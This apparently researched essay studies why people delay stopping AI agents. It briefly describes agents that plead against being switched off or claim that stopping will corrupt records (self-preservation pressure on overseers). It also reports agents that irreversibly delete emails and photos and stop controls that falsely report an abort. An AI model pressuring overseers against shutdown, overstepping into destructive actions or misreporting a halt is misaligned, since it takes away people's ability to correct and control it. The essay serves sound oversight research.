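# How emotional conflict delays human intervention on AI systems

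## What happens between a warning and a stopped AI system

Human intervention on an AI system means pausing, stopping, correcting or overriding it while it is running. Organisations often rely on this as a last safeguard, and some laws require that it be possible. The need for it has grown with AI agents, systems that take actions by themselves, such as running code, sending messages or changing records. A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong sentence, but an agent may have deleted files by the time anyone notices its mistake.

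How long a person takes to intervene on an AI system depends partly on how they feel about doing it. They may hesitate because the alarm could be false, because stopping the system could hurt someone who depends on it, or because the system pleads to be left running. These situations can cause emotional conflict, in which feelings such as sympathy, guilt or fear oppose another reason for acting. Judging how much delay this conflict can cause first requires knowing at which steps between the warning and the shutdown it can occur.

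*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 publicly documented incidents, one of which shows most of the sequence from warning to shutdown. A director of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) at Meta watched an agent running on the OpenClaw software begin to mass-delete her Gmail inbox. She sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but they had no effect. By the time she got to her computer and killed the process, the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

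### The five stages

The person must first notice the warning, which may be a sound, a message, a line in a log or odd behaviour. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and note that monitoring can fail because the cue never reaches the person. In one incident collected by Wang and colleagues, a user asked the agent Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs disappeared. Response time runs from the start of a warning to the person's first effective action, so damage that an agent does before any warning must be counted separately.

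Next the person has to **understand** what the warning means. Activity is a poor sign of understanding. In the experiment behind *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a silent defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

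Then the person must **decide**. Decision time is the part of response time that the person spends choosing, after noticing and understanding the situation. On the account that Gaube and colleagues give, overseers gather evidence from cues until it warrants intervention, and the perceived costs of errors and of interventions influence how they read it. If so, a person who thinks a wrong stop would be costly should want more evidence before making one, and evidence usually takes time to arrive. (Gaube and colleagues list these costs under interpretation, not under decision, which is a fair warning that the line between the second and third stages is easier to draw on paper than in a person.)

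People can often **act** by pressing a key, but not always. In the inbox case, the phone commands were ineffective, so the response time includes both those commands and the trip to the computer. A person may also lack permission to stop the system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) imagines an agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child with no account on the system. The child may see the danger but be unable to order the agent to stop.

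The last delay is **halt** time, which runs from the person's action until the system stops having effects. This can be much later than when the system reports having stopped. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) tested this on a harness, the software that runs an AI model and connects it to tools. The testers pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard interrupt, during a 30-second command. In all three trials, the harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command kept running until it finished its work.

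Other papers report similar problems. *Airlock* (2026) surveyed agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, and found that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative, meaning the running task has to notice the request and stop itself. Only killing a process forces it to stop. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks and found that in all six, actions could still take effect after a stop control had reported a pause, cancellation or timeout. Perez notes that even a halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent.

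Put together, the stages give a simple sum:

**total delay = notice + understand + decide + act + halt**

The first four terms make up response time. Aviation has long used a similar sum. The FAA's *Pilots’ Role in Collision Avoidance* (2016), guidance from the US aviation regulator since replaced by a later edition, adds up the time a pilot needs to avoid another aircraft: 0.1 seconds to see it, 1.0 to recognise it, 5.0 to become aware of the collision course, 4.0 to decide which way to turn, 0.4 for the muscles to react and 2.0 for the aircraft to respond. The circular calls the 12.5-second total the average person's reaction time, although the last two seconds are the aircraft's lag. Becoming aware of the danger and deciding what to do take nine of the pilot's 10.5 seconds. These figures are of little use for estimating delays with AI agents, but the method still applies, including counting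 the machine's own lag.

Emotional conflict should mainly lengthen the time a person takes to decide, and the time they take to understand the warning when the cues disagree. It may also delay the action itself, if the person reaches for the control and draws back or tries something milder first. Noticing depends mostly on attention and how the warning is displayed, though the cry-wolf effect, meaning slower or missing responses to an alarm that has often been false, could begin there. Once a stop is triggered, the software determines how long it takes, but a reluctant person may choose a gentler kind of stop that takes longer to work. The quantity to estimate is therefore the extra decision time in a conflicted case compared with a similar case without conflict.

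For one person in one episode, the times for each stage add up to the total delay by definition, because the stages divide a single stretch of time. Adding times from different studies relies on the assumption that the stages don't overlap. People go back for another look after they have half decided, and they may start towards the control while still working out what is wrong. If overlapping stages are measured separately and added together, the shared time is counted twice.

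### Three sources of conflict

One source of conflict is contradictory information. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that monitors industrial equipment and recommends replacing a pump because the pressure fluctuates. Such systems often give false alarms when a plant first introduces them. If the pump looks and sounds normal to the operator, she has to decide whether to trust the system's warning or her own observations. A further measurement would help her decide.

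A supervisor may hesitate to stop an AI system even when she knows all the facts, because she faces a moral conflict, a choice in which each option breaks a moral rule or harms someone. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent begins to cancel routine appointments by mistake while still arranging urgent transfers correctly. If the supervisor stops the agent, patients wait longer for urgent transfers, but if she lets it run, other patients lose their appointments.

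The remaining source of emotional conflict is sympathy for the system itself. If a companion robot asks in a frightened voice not to be switched off, its owner may wait, even when the robot's condition is clear and nobody else would suffer from switching it off. The request can be hard to refuse even if the owner hasn't decided whether the robot can feel anything.

Real cases can mix these. An agent's plea may also contain a factual claim, such as that stopping now will corrupt a customer's records. The person then has to judge whether the claim is true, whether the loss would be acceptable, and how much the manner of the plea is swaying them. The three are still worth separating because experimenters have mostly studied them separately and because they need different remedies. Better instruments can settle a disagreement between readings, but they help much less when someone already believes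 the readings and feels bad about stopping the system.

### Approving and interrupting

How much harm a hesitation causes depends on what the system does in the meantime. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, divide human involvement by its causal role. In one arrangement, the process cannot produce its result without a person's approval. In the other, it runs to the end by default, but a person can redirect or stop it. The paper points to a well-known scale of automation on which these arrangements are adjacent. At level 5, the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves; at level 6, it allows a limited time for a veto and then goes ahead. If the person freezes, the action waits at level 5, provided the approval requirement works, but goes ahead at level 6.

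The common phrase "human in the loop" blurs together different jobs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it to separate origins in aviation, where the human's job was to prevent unintended harm, in autonomous weapons, where it was to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, where it was to supply feedback for training.

Gates would be safer if people used them as intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one request partway through the session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.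 Anthropic was arguing for an automated replacement. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so people guarding their own work might do better. Even so, the failure is large, and the testers seem to have answered before reading the request rather than hesitated over it.

Users push back more when they judge a whole plan, rejecting 39% of plans. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode that builds on this, in which the user approves a plan at the start and can still intervene at any point while the agent carries it out. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team subscription plans have by default replaced action-by-action requests with an automated check, which leaves the person to interrupt the agent. With fast agents, delay causes harm when the person needs to interrupt.

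### Pausing and terminating

A pause is a reversible stop that keeps the system's state and lets the task resume. Termination ends the task or discards the state. Herrmann wants intervention to work like a pause, not an emergency stop button, and gives the example of a self-parking car. The driver sees a group of preschool children approaching, halts the car until they have passed, and then lets it finish parking. If the children were never going to come near, she has lost only a few seconds. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a software version in which the pause captures the agent's execution state and holds it until a set condition resolves or a time limit runs out. Execution then continues from that state. The time limit matters because an agent that resumes when it expires can continue while a person is still deciding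 whether to stop it.

If people need more evidence before taking a more drastic step, they should find it easier to pause an AI system than to terminate it, and conflict should delay a pause less. This is an inference, and it depends on the pause being as reversible as it looks. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with AI coding agents, found stops that did not give people a stable state to reason from, including a capped schedule that kept firing and a "Continue" button that replayed the same block. It also distinguishes restoring the conversation with an agent from restoring the files and outside systems the agent has changed. The conversation may be fully restored while some of those changes remain in place.

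Even a reversible stop can be dangerous if it is abrupt. Perez explains that machinery standards distinguish an immediate cut of power from a controlled stop. A chemical plant controls heat, pressure and reactive material while it runs, and halting it abruptly can cause the release that the operator wanted to prevent. An emergency stop on an escalator can throw riders off their feet. Hesitating before stopping a system is therefore not always irrational or soft-hearted, because the stop itself may be dangerous.

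### Why a mean response time misleads

Studies often summarise response times by their mean, which is a poor guide to whether people will stop a system in time. Suppose ten supervisors each have two minutes to stop a system. Eight act after 5 seconds, one acts after 60 seconds, and one never acts. The mean can include only the nine who acted, and it is about 11 seconds. If the harm becomes irreversible after 20 seconds, the mean is well within the limit even though two of the ten supervisors failed to stop the system in time.

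The mean response time becomes even more misleading if conflict grows stronger. If the supervisor who took 60 seconds now cannot bring himself to act at all, the mean falls from 11 seconds to 5, and the group appears faster even though one more person did not intervene. The median among responders does not reveal the change either, since it is 5 seconds in both cases. Detecting the change requires the share of all supervisors who have acted by each deadline. The length of the observation is also needed, because a non-response means only that the person did not intervene within that period.

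People who never act are common enough to matter. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and became caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Those riders were strangers with no assigned duty, but professionals also fail to act. Perez cites a finding from aviation that only about 3% of unstable landing approaches end in the go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) that the rules require, even though pilots are trained, responsible for the aircraft and have the controls in their hands.

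When a supervisor doesn't stop an AI agent, the record of her actions doesn't show why. She may have watched the agent and judged it to be fine, been too unsure to act, or noticed nothing. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to know what she noticed and intended, as well as what she did.

### Evidence from other settings

No published study of people supervising present-day AI agents appears to measure the whole delay from a warning until the agent's effects stop. Wang and colleagues sorted cases from incident records into 12 kinds of failure, including errors nobody noticed, problems that left no time to intervene, and stops that did not work. None of the 12 covers a person who could have stopped the agent but hesitated. This may be because hesitation is rare or because news reports seldom record it.

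Estimates of the human part therefore have to draw on alarm studies, experiments with moral dilemmas and experiments in which people switch off robots. All three differ from supervising an AI agent. Wang and colleagues observe that earlier research on supervising automation dealt with trained operators of machines with fixed functions, whereas many people who supervise agents are ordinary users who have delegated an open-ended task in everyday language. A written moral dilemma gives the reader the facts and the options, so it leaves out most of the noticing and understanding. A robot in the room has a body and perhaps a voice, unlike a coding agent in a terminal window. These differences could raise or lower an estimate, and the direction will vary by stage.

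## How long people take to answer alarms

Any estimate of the delay that emotional conflict adds has to start with how long people take to respond when a warning is clear and they have no reason to resist it. The best data come from driving and aviation, where a machine requires a person to act within seconds and instruments record when the person does. Alarm research also covers a mild conflict without sympathy or guilt, in which a person hears an alarm but remembers that the last few were false.

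### Taking back the wheel

A partly self-driving car hands control back to the driver when it meets something it cannot handle, usually with a sound or light called a takeover request. Takeover time runs from that request, or from the hazard itself if the car gives none, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button, so it measures response time and excludes halt time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The mean of the 520 group averages from these studies was 2.72 seconds.

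The averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and differences between the experiments explain much of that range. Drivers who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while those at the slow end had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which comes closer to isolating the effect of each change.

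| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time available | +1.35 s |
| Phone or other device in the hand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Takeover request given, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Warning by sound, instead of by light alone* | −1.41 s |

*Five or fewer studies.

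The effect of available time matters most for judging hesitation. Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, because they check the mirrors and settle into position first. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a distinction from older braking research between how fast a driver can act and how fast the driver is motivated to act. A slow answer is therefore weak evidence of reluctance. A supervisor who takes 20 seconds to answer a request that allows 60 may feel no conflict at all, so a fair measure of the delay caused by conflict has to give conflicted and unconflicted cases the same deadline.

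The standard deviation of the 520 averages was 1.45 seconds, but that figure describes differences between groups, not between drivers. In an experiment by Melcher and colleagues, drivers had 10 seconds to take over, and their times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds, with a median of 3.5. Takeover times usually have this long tail on the slow side, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) compares this experiment with several others. Takeover took 2.65 seconds on average across them, and the warning times that researchers recommended were 6 seconds longer than that.

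Simulator studies may overstate how long people take to respond. Liang and colleagues calculated an average time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. That is less than half the figure from the meta-analysis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers may hurry less in a simulator because they feel less danger. The manufacturers' drivers may also have been watching the road more closely than people whom an experimenter had told to read or play a game.

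Other features of the research make people look fast. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through more than one condition, and practice shortens response times by about a second. A person supervising an AI agent may face a real emergency only once, without practice. The reported averages also leave out drivers who never reacted.

Fear and distress are harder to quantify. None of the 18 variables that Zhang and colleagues coded describes how the driver feels. Liang and colleagues include arousal, the general level of bodily and mental activation, among 23 influences on takeover time. High arousal can counteract sleepiness for a while, but too much can impair performance, as when stress makes a driver overreact. A frightened driver might therefore take the wheel sooner but steer worse.

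Even a precise measurement of that effect would be weak evidence about reluctance to stop an AI system. A driver who is afraid of crashing wants to take the wheel and should take it, so the fear creates no emotional conflict. Takeover studies are most useful as a baseline for how long motivated people take to respond when a working control is within reach.

### Collision warnings in the cockpit

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control. It first announces nearby traffic so that the pilots can look for it. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend" that leaves the pilots little to work out. An older FAA estimate for avoiding another aircraft by eye allowed the pilot 10.5 seconds before the aircraft began to respond. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS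 RA Using Radar Data* gives the expected response time to a resolution advisory as five seconds. If the advisory then changes, the model in *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* uses an assumed delay of 2.5 seconds before the pilot starts to react.

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (2022), a study by EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, found a different pattern in radar recordings of real flights in the core of European airspace. According to Drozdowski and Michalski's summary in *What's Going On Up There?*, the data covered nine million flight hours. Pilots followed 38% of the advisories, and in 58% of cases they either did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Compliance was markedly better 12 seconds after the advisory, so some pilots were probably responding late rather than refusing, but even then pilots were flying almost a third of the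 advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reported that compliance with plain instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the advisory lasted, and that opposite reactions reached 22%.

These percentages should be read with caution because radar tracks the aircraft rather than the pilot's control inputs, so a prompt but gentle pull on the controls can look like no response. Scoring the same data a second way produced significantly fewer cases of pilots ignoring the advisory or flying against it, though the study still judged compliance to be low. Pilots also sometimes have good reason not to follow an advisory. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, pilots reported not following about 11% of advisories. The most common reason, in 45% of those cases, was that the crew had seen the other aircraft and decided for themselves. In another 15%, the advisory ended before anyone could react.

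The gap between 11% in the survey and 58% on radar is too large for legitimate exceptions to explain easily. Some pilots may have believed they were complying when their aircraft was climbing too slowly to count. Anyone who plans around a five-second response is expecting more than most of these crews achieved on the stricter scoring. The crews were trained professionals with the controls in front of them and an instruction of one or two words.

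### Compliance and reliance

Distrust of an alarm changes what people do both when it sounds and between alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing other work while it is silent. A supervisor who halts an AI agent whenever a monitor flags it is complying, and one who answers email until the monitor flags something is relying on it. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance because people stop believing the alarm, and misses (dangers that trigger no alarm) should reduce reliance because people stop assuming that silence means there is no danger.

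Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this division on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to steer a drifting target while watching a gauge for failures. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The fourth group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

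As expected, students in the fourth group, whose alarm missed some failures, responded to every real alarm but also reported a failure in 18% of the trials in which nothing was wrong and the alarm was silent. Students with the perfect alarm did so in 7% of these trials.

False alarms did more damage than missed failures. Students who heard many false alarms steered worse even while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. They were also less accurate at telling failures from normal readings than students whose alarm missed most failures. They still acted on 93% of the real alarms and only 35% of the false ones. They could check the gauge themselves, though it was deliberately hard to read, and an easier one might have taken less of their attention. If this carries over to people overseeing AI agents, a monitor with many false alarms takes up their attention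 even when it is silent.

In the first experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, 12 student pilots flew a similar steering task while watching a traffic display for aircraft that would come too close. The automated alert was right 75% of the time. Average response times ranged from about 7 to 10 seconds, roughly three times the average for drivers. The pilots had to work out from the display whether two paths would meet, and the experimenters had told them to give steering slightly higher priority than detection.

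Waiting also had a benefit in that task, because the other aircraft's path became clearer with time. Wickens and Colcombe predicted that distrust would make pilots slower and possibly more accurate. With an alert set to produce four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied less, but their accuracy and steering both improved. A delay caused by distrust can therefore be useful, depending on what the system does in the meantime. An AI agent can do a lot of damage while its supervisor waits for more information.

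### The cry-wolf effect

How much people distrust an alarm should depend on how often it has been right when it sounded. The usual measure is called positive predictive value:

**positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)**

An alarm's positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are real, can be very low even for a good detector if danger is rare. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of an AI agent's dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 1,000 actions, the monitor will raise about 51 alarms, and on average slightly less than one will be real, so the positive predictive value is about 2%. Designers often lower it further by making alarms more sensitive, since they usually consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm.

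Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, summarise two earlier experiments on how the share of alarms that are real affects people's responses. Getty and colleagues found that people mostly answered quickly when 39% or more of the alarms were real, and mostly slowly when only 25% were. Bliss and colleagues found that most people matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so if half were real, they answered about half.

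Matching works badly, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. If 75 of 100 alarms are real and a person answers 75 without knowing which are real, they will miss about 19 of the real ones. Someone who thinks a missed danger is worse than a wasted response would do better to answer all 100. Only about one in ten participants followed such an all-or-nothing rule.

Manzey and colleagues then ran four experiments with 256 participants in all. In the first, 56 students did a quality-control task with an alarm whose positive predictive value was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and they could not check whether an alarm was real. At 50% or below, most of them left a significant number of alarms unanswered.

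Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) concluded in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* that false alerts were not producing a cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers. They analysed 495 alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 45% were false, and the share ranged from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were real or that these controllers answered later.

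One reason is that controllers could see the traffic. Many had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, and a controller who does that has a response time below zero if the clock starts at the alert. Ignoring a false alert is also correct if the controller has looked at the screen and knows it to be false. (The alerts did matter more for conflicts that were hard to picture. For those, controllers leaned on the system's silence more and complied with its alerts less.)

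Another reason may be that the alerts were not false often enough. Of the alerts, 42% were real, and Getty's participants still answered quickly when only 39% were. If so, the field and laboratory results disagree less than they seem to, and neither gives much reason to expect quick responses to a monitor whose alarms are real 2% of the time. The air traffic study also included only about 270 true alerts, so it could have overlooked a small effect on how many were missed.

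A different rule of thumb comes from Wickens and Dixon, who reviewed 22 studies and found that people performed worse with an automated aid than with none when its overall reliability was below about 70%. Overall reliability is the share of an alarm system's outputs, including silences, that are correct. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2012) tested the 70% rule on 65 engineering students, who had to spot engine malfunctions during a simulated flight while doing two other tasks. The alarms signalled between 69% and 94% of the malfunctions, and one group had no alarm.

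The group with the 69% alarm did not do worse at spotting malfunctions. But eye-tracking showed that these students eventually looked at the engine gauges about as much as the group without an alarm, so the alarm was saving them no effort. This only partly supports the threshold, and the alarms in the experiment missed malfunctions rather than giving false alarms.

The threshold has another problem when applied to AI monitors, because reliability combines errors that have different effects. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, both faulty alarm systems were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. Yet every alarm from the system prone to misses was real, compared with 56% of alarms from the system prone to false alarms. The imagined monitor above is right about 95% of the time and would clear the 70% threshold, even though 98% of its alarms are false. When danger is rare, positive predictive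 value is the better guide to whether people will still pay attention to alarms.

### Checking an alarm before acting

Most people who supervise an AI agent can check an alarm against other information, such as a log or the files the agent has changed. When Manzey and colleagues let participants check each alarm against the underlying data in their second experiment, the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. It stayed small in the third experiment, which made checking more laborious. In the fourth, the researchers gave participants an additional task, expecting busier people to check less and go back to guessing, and the workload did affect the result.

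People also check automation more when it performs worse, and more often obey it without checking when its alarms are usually right, according to a meta-analysis in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024). In Schuler's own experiments, participants learned from feedback after each trial and gave up some accuracy to keep more attention for a second task. That trade is reasonable in a laboratory game, but it could be a poor one if the second task is email and the first is monitoring an agent with access to a customer database.

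People who check an alarm instead of ignoring it respond more slowly, and how much more slowly depends on what there is to check. Driving gives a lower bound. Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, found that young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic. In heavy traffic, where they had more to look at and a harder choice to make, they took 3.52 seconds, about a second longer. The student pilots' 7 to 10 seconds is closer to the time needed to read a display and judge what it shows. Neither the drivers nor the pilots had to open a log, find the relevant entry and understand what an agent was trying to do, which could easily take minutes.

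The alarm research gives no general figure for how long checking an alarm delays the response, so an organisation would have to time its own supervisors using its own tools. It should report response times for checked alarms separately. Suppose a check takes 40 seconds and supervisors check half of all alarms. The average response time rises by only 20 seconds, but if the harm becomes irreversible after 30 seconds, the response to every real alarm that someone checked comes too late.

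The time spent checking should also not count as emotional conflict. If a supervisor reads the log for 40 seconds and then stops the agent without feeling conflicted, the delay happened because the alarm is unreliable.

### Contradictory instructions at Überlingen

A check can also make matters worse if the second source contradicts the first and the person has no rule about which to follow. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people aboard died. Both crews had TCAS, and the same air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation agency BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders and radar.

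The Tupolev's captain, an instructor, sat in the right-hand seat. The pilot at the controls sat on the left, and a copilot with no official duty on that flight sat behind them.

| Time (UTC) | Before impact | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 s | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 s | Controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly; the captain orders a descent while he is still speaking | |
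| 21:34:56 | 36 s | Pilot pushes the controls forward; in the same second TCAS sounds "climb, climb" | TCAS sounds "descend, descend"; about two seconds later the captain starts down |
| 21:34:59 | 33 s | Copilot points out the instruction to climb; the captain replies that the controller is guiding them down; the copilot questions this | |
| 21:35:02 | 30 s | Pilot pulls the controls back, and the descent stops getting steeper | |
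| 21:35:03 | 29 s | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:05 | 27 s | Pilot pushes forward again; the descent passes 2,000 feet a minute | |
| 21:35:10 | 22 s | | TCAS tells the crew to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | 13 s | | Crew reports its TCAS descent by radio; the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:24 | 8 s | TCAS tells the crew to climb faster; the copilot points this out | |
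| 21:35:31 | 1 s | Pilot pulls back abruptly and applies full thrust | Captain already has the controls fully forward |
| 21:35:32 | 0 s | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Both crews responded within seconds. The Boeing's captain, alone at the controls while his copilot was in the lavatory, began to act in about two seconds. The Tupolev's pilot began to descend seven seconds into the controller's radio message, which lasted almost eight. The contradictory advisory arrived just as he was carrying out the controller's instruction.

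If the recordings show any hesitation, it is in the next nine seconds. The copilot objected, the pilot eased the controls back, the controller repeated himself, and the pilot pushed forward again, three seconds after pulling back. The pull may have reflected doubt, but the recorders captured only words and control movements, so this is an inference.

The conflict mainly affected which action the crew took. In the BFU's view, the captain had to decide instantly and on his own authority because he faced two urgent, opposing demands. The BFU suggests that he may have expected controllers to be right, doubted that TCAS could override a controller, or not known that the other aircraft's system would normally be issuing the opposite instruction. One passage in the manuals prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but another described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.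 The pilots had taken a TCAS course but had never practised responding to its advisories in a simulator.

Their attempts to check the situation also misled them. The controller told them the traffic was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but it was coming from the left. The captain asked where it was, and the copilot answered correctly. The navigator thought it would pass beneath them.

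The longest delay that night occurred on the ground. To keep the aircraft properly separated, the controller had to order the descent by 21:33:49, but he gave the order a minute later because he had not noticed the danger in time. This delay was several times longer than any apparent indecision in the cockpit. He was working two stations alone while his colleague rested, and a delayed arrival and a faulty telephone connection were taking up his attention. A visual warning on his screen would have alerted him about two and a half minutes before the collision, but it was unavailable because of maintenance on the radar system.

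The accident is good evidence that contradictory instructions can lead people to act promptly but wrongly. The Tupolev's crew would have passed a test that recorded only the time to the first control movement. The accident is also evidence that questions of authority, such as whether a supervisor should believe the monitor or the colleague who says the AI agent is fine, are better settled before the alarm sounds than in the half-minute after it.

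The Überlingen accident cannot show how much the conflicting instructions delayed the crew, because nobody knows how the same crew would have responded to "climb" if the controller had said nothing. The Boeing's captain received his advisory in the same second without a contradictory order, but he also had different training, flew a different aircraft and was not already committed to a manoeuvre, so comparing the two responses does not isolate the effect of the conflict. Investigators also examined this case because it ended in a collision. Crews who wavered for nine seconds and then climbed to safety would not have left a comparable record, so nobody can tell from Überlingen whether its nine seconds were typical, unusually long or unusually short. To find out, researchers would need many crews to fly the same approach in a simulator, some with the contradictory instruction and some without.

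## How much time moral conflict adds

Psychologists can measure how much time moral conflict adds by timing the same person's answers to a story that leaves them torn and one that does not. The Überlingen accident allows no such comparison, because nobody can rerun it without the controller's order to descend. Experiments with moral dilemmas have made the comparison since 2001, and their estimates of the extra time range from almost nothing to about three and a half seconds. The range is wide partly because researchers disagree about what a slow answer means, and a simple model of how people decide makes that disagreement easier to follow.

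### The drift diffusion model

The drift diffusion model represents a decision as a running tally of evidence. Suppose a supervisor is deciding whether to stop an AI agent. Whatever she notices or remembers moves the tally up, towards stopping the agent, or down, towards leaving it alone. She stops the agent if the tally reaches an upper boundary and decides to let it run if the tally reaches a lower one.

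How long this takes depends on three quantities. The drift rate, v, is the net rate at which evidence builds up in favour of one choice. The noise, s, is how much the tally jumps about on the way. The boundary, a, is how far the tally must travel from its starting point in either direction, so a cautious person has a larger a. Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give the average decision time for a tally that starts midway between the boundaries. In these letters it is:

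**mean decision time = (a ÷ v) × tanh(av ÷ s²)**

The function tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, rises from 0 towards 1 as the quantity in brackets grows. When the evidence is strong, tanh is close to 1, so the decision time is about distance divided by speed, a ÷ v. As v gets close to zero, the decision time approaches a² ÷ s², because only noise moves the tally to a boundary. The formula covers only the choice itself, and modellers usually add a separate term for the time taken to see the warning and press the key.

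Here are some worked cases with s set to 1 and evidence that on balance favours stopping.

| Case | v | a | Mean decision time | Share who stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 s | 99% |
| Conflicting evidence | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 s | 71% |
| Clear evidence, more caution | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 s | over 99% |
| Conflicting evidence, more caution | 0.3 | 2.0 | 3.6 s | 77% |
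| Conflicting evidence, leaning towards not stopping* | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.8 s | 43% |

*The tally starts halfway to the lower boundary.

These values of v and a are invented but not unrealistic. Srivastava and colleagues note that av ÷ s² is typically of the order of 1 when researchers fit the model to real two-choice experiments, and in the table it ranges from 0.45 to 3.

Conflict slows the decision because the reasons for and against stopping partly cancel out. When v falls from 1.5 to 0.3, the average decision takes about 1.1 seconds longer. Decision times also vary more, with a standard deviation of 1.7 seconds instead of 0.6.

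Caution adds more delay when the evidence conflicts. Raising the boundary by a third adds about 0.3 seconds to the clear decision and 1.5 seconds to the conflicted one. The higher boundary increases the share of conflicted supervisors who stop the agent only from 71% to 77%. When v is close to zero, decision time grows with the square of the boundary, so a person who requires twice as much evidence takes four times as long.

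In the last row, a supervisor who already leans towards leaving the agent alone decides slightly faster than one with an open mind, but stops the agent much less often. Measuring only average response time would make her look like the better supervisor.

This model is also an odd fit for supervision because reaching either boundary ends the deliberation. Even a supervisor with no net evidence either way decides in 2.25 seconds on average. But a supervisor who does not stop an agent has rarely made a final decision, since she can keep watching. Srivastava and colleagues also describe a version with a single boundary, which may suit supervision better. In that version, only stopping the agent ends the deliberation, and the average time is a ÷ v. The average is still 1.0 second with clear evidence, but it rises to 5.0 seconds with conflicting evidence, and about 13% of supervisors have still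 not acted after 10 seconds. As v approaches zero, the average grows without limit.

Nobody seems to have fitted the single-boundary version of the model to people overseeing AI agents, so applying it to them is an inference. If that inference is right, dilemma experiments understate the delay, because they make every participant answer yes or no.

### What conflict and caution change

There is decent evidence that close moral choices have a lower drift rate. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (Zhu, Grueschow and colleagues, 2026), volunteers rated how severe a moral violation each picture showed. In a brain scanner, they then saw the pictures in pairs and chose the worse violation in each. The researchers defined conflict as 100% minus the difference between the two ratings, so a pair that a volunteer had rated 80% and 75% had a conflict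 of 95%.

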